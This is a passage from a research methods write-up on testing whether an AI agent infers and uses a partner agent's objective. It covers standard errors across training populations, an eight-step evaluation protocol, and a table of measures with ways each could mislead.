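| 1 | 10,000 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
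| 40 | 100 | 0.017 |

Treating the 10,000 episodes from one population as independent would give a standard error of 0.004, which is 25 times too small. With ten populations, running ten times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error, while training four times as many populations halves it. Matiisen and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and free landmark in each of five training runs, so their 45 averages come from only five independent runs.

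Observations can also be dependent for reasons other than training. If A is a fixed algorithm, such as exact inverse planning, there is no population to retrain, so the experimenter should count separately drawn targets and layouts. Repeated runs of one language model measure that model's variability but don't support general claims about language models. The shared mistakes in Hanabi suggest that three copies of a model provide less evidence than three independent observers.

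### A compact protocol

An experiment on the forager example could combine these checks as follows:

1. Compute B's policy from a reward function, and draw B's objective afresh in each episode.
2. Before testing A, calculate how well exact inference, an observer told B's objective and each simple rule would do in every layout. Choose a set of layouts in which every simple rule fails at least once.
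3. Decide on the main score and the number of populations in advance, then train each population from a different random start.
4. Test A with objectives, layouts and partners that were absent from training.
5. Record A's probabilities before B moves, along with its inferred reward function if it has one.
6. Repeat the test with an unrelated forager's record in place of B's, and again with B's true objective given to A.
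7. If A is a neural network, train a probe on some partners and test it on others. Then edit what the probe reads, compare the effect with random and wrong-target edits, and let the game continue.
8. Calculate the margin of error from differences between populations, and report each layout separately.

| Measure | What a good score supports | How A could still pass without inferring and using B's objective |
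|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | The inferred reward ranks B's options correctly in the situations compared | A learned the usual objective in training, or never acts on what it inferred |
| Regret | Acting on the inferred reward loses little in the layouts tested | A wrong reward has the same best action |
| Prediction, with calibration | A can predict B and knows how reliable its predictions are | A rule about B's habits fits every layout tested |
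| A's own reward | A does well alongside B | A has a strategy that works with any partner |
| Answers to questions | A can state what B wants | A ignores its own answers when it acts |
| Probe | A's activations contain information about B's objective | The information comes from the layout, or A never uses it |
| Intervention | A's actions depend on that information | The edit changed A's action directly |
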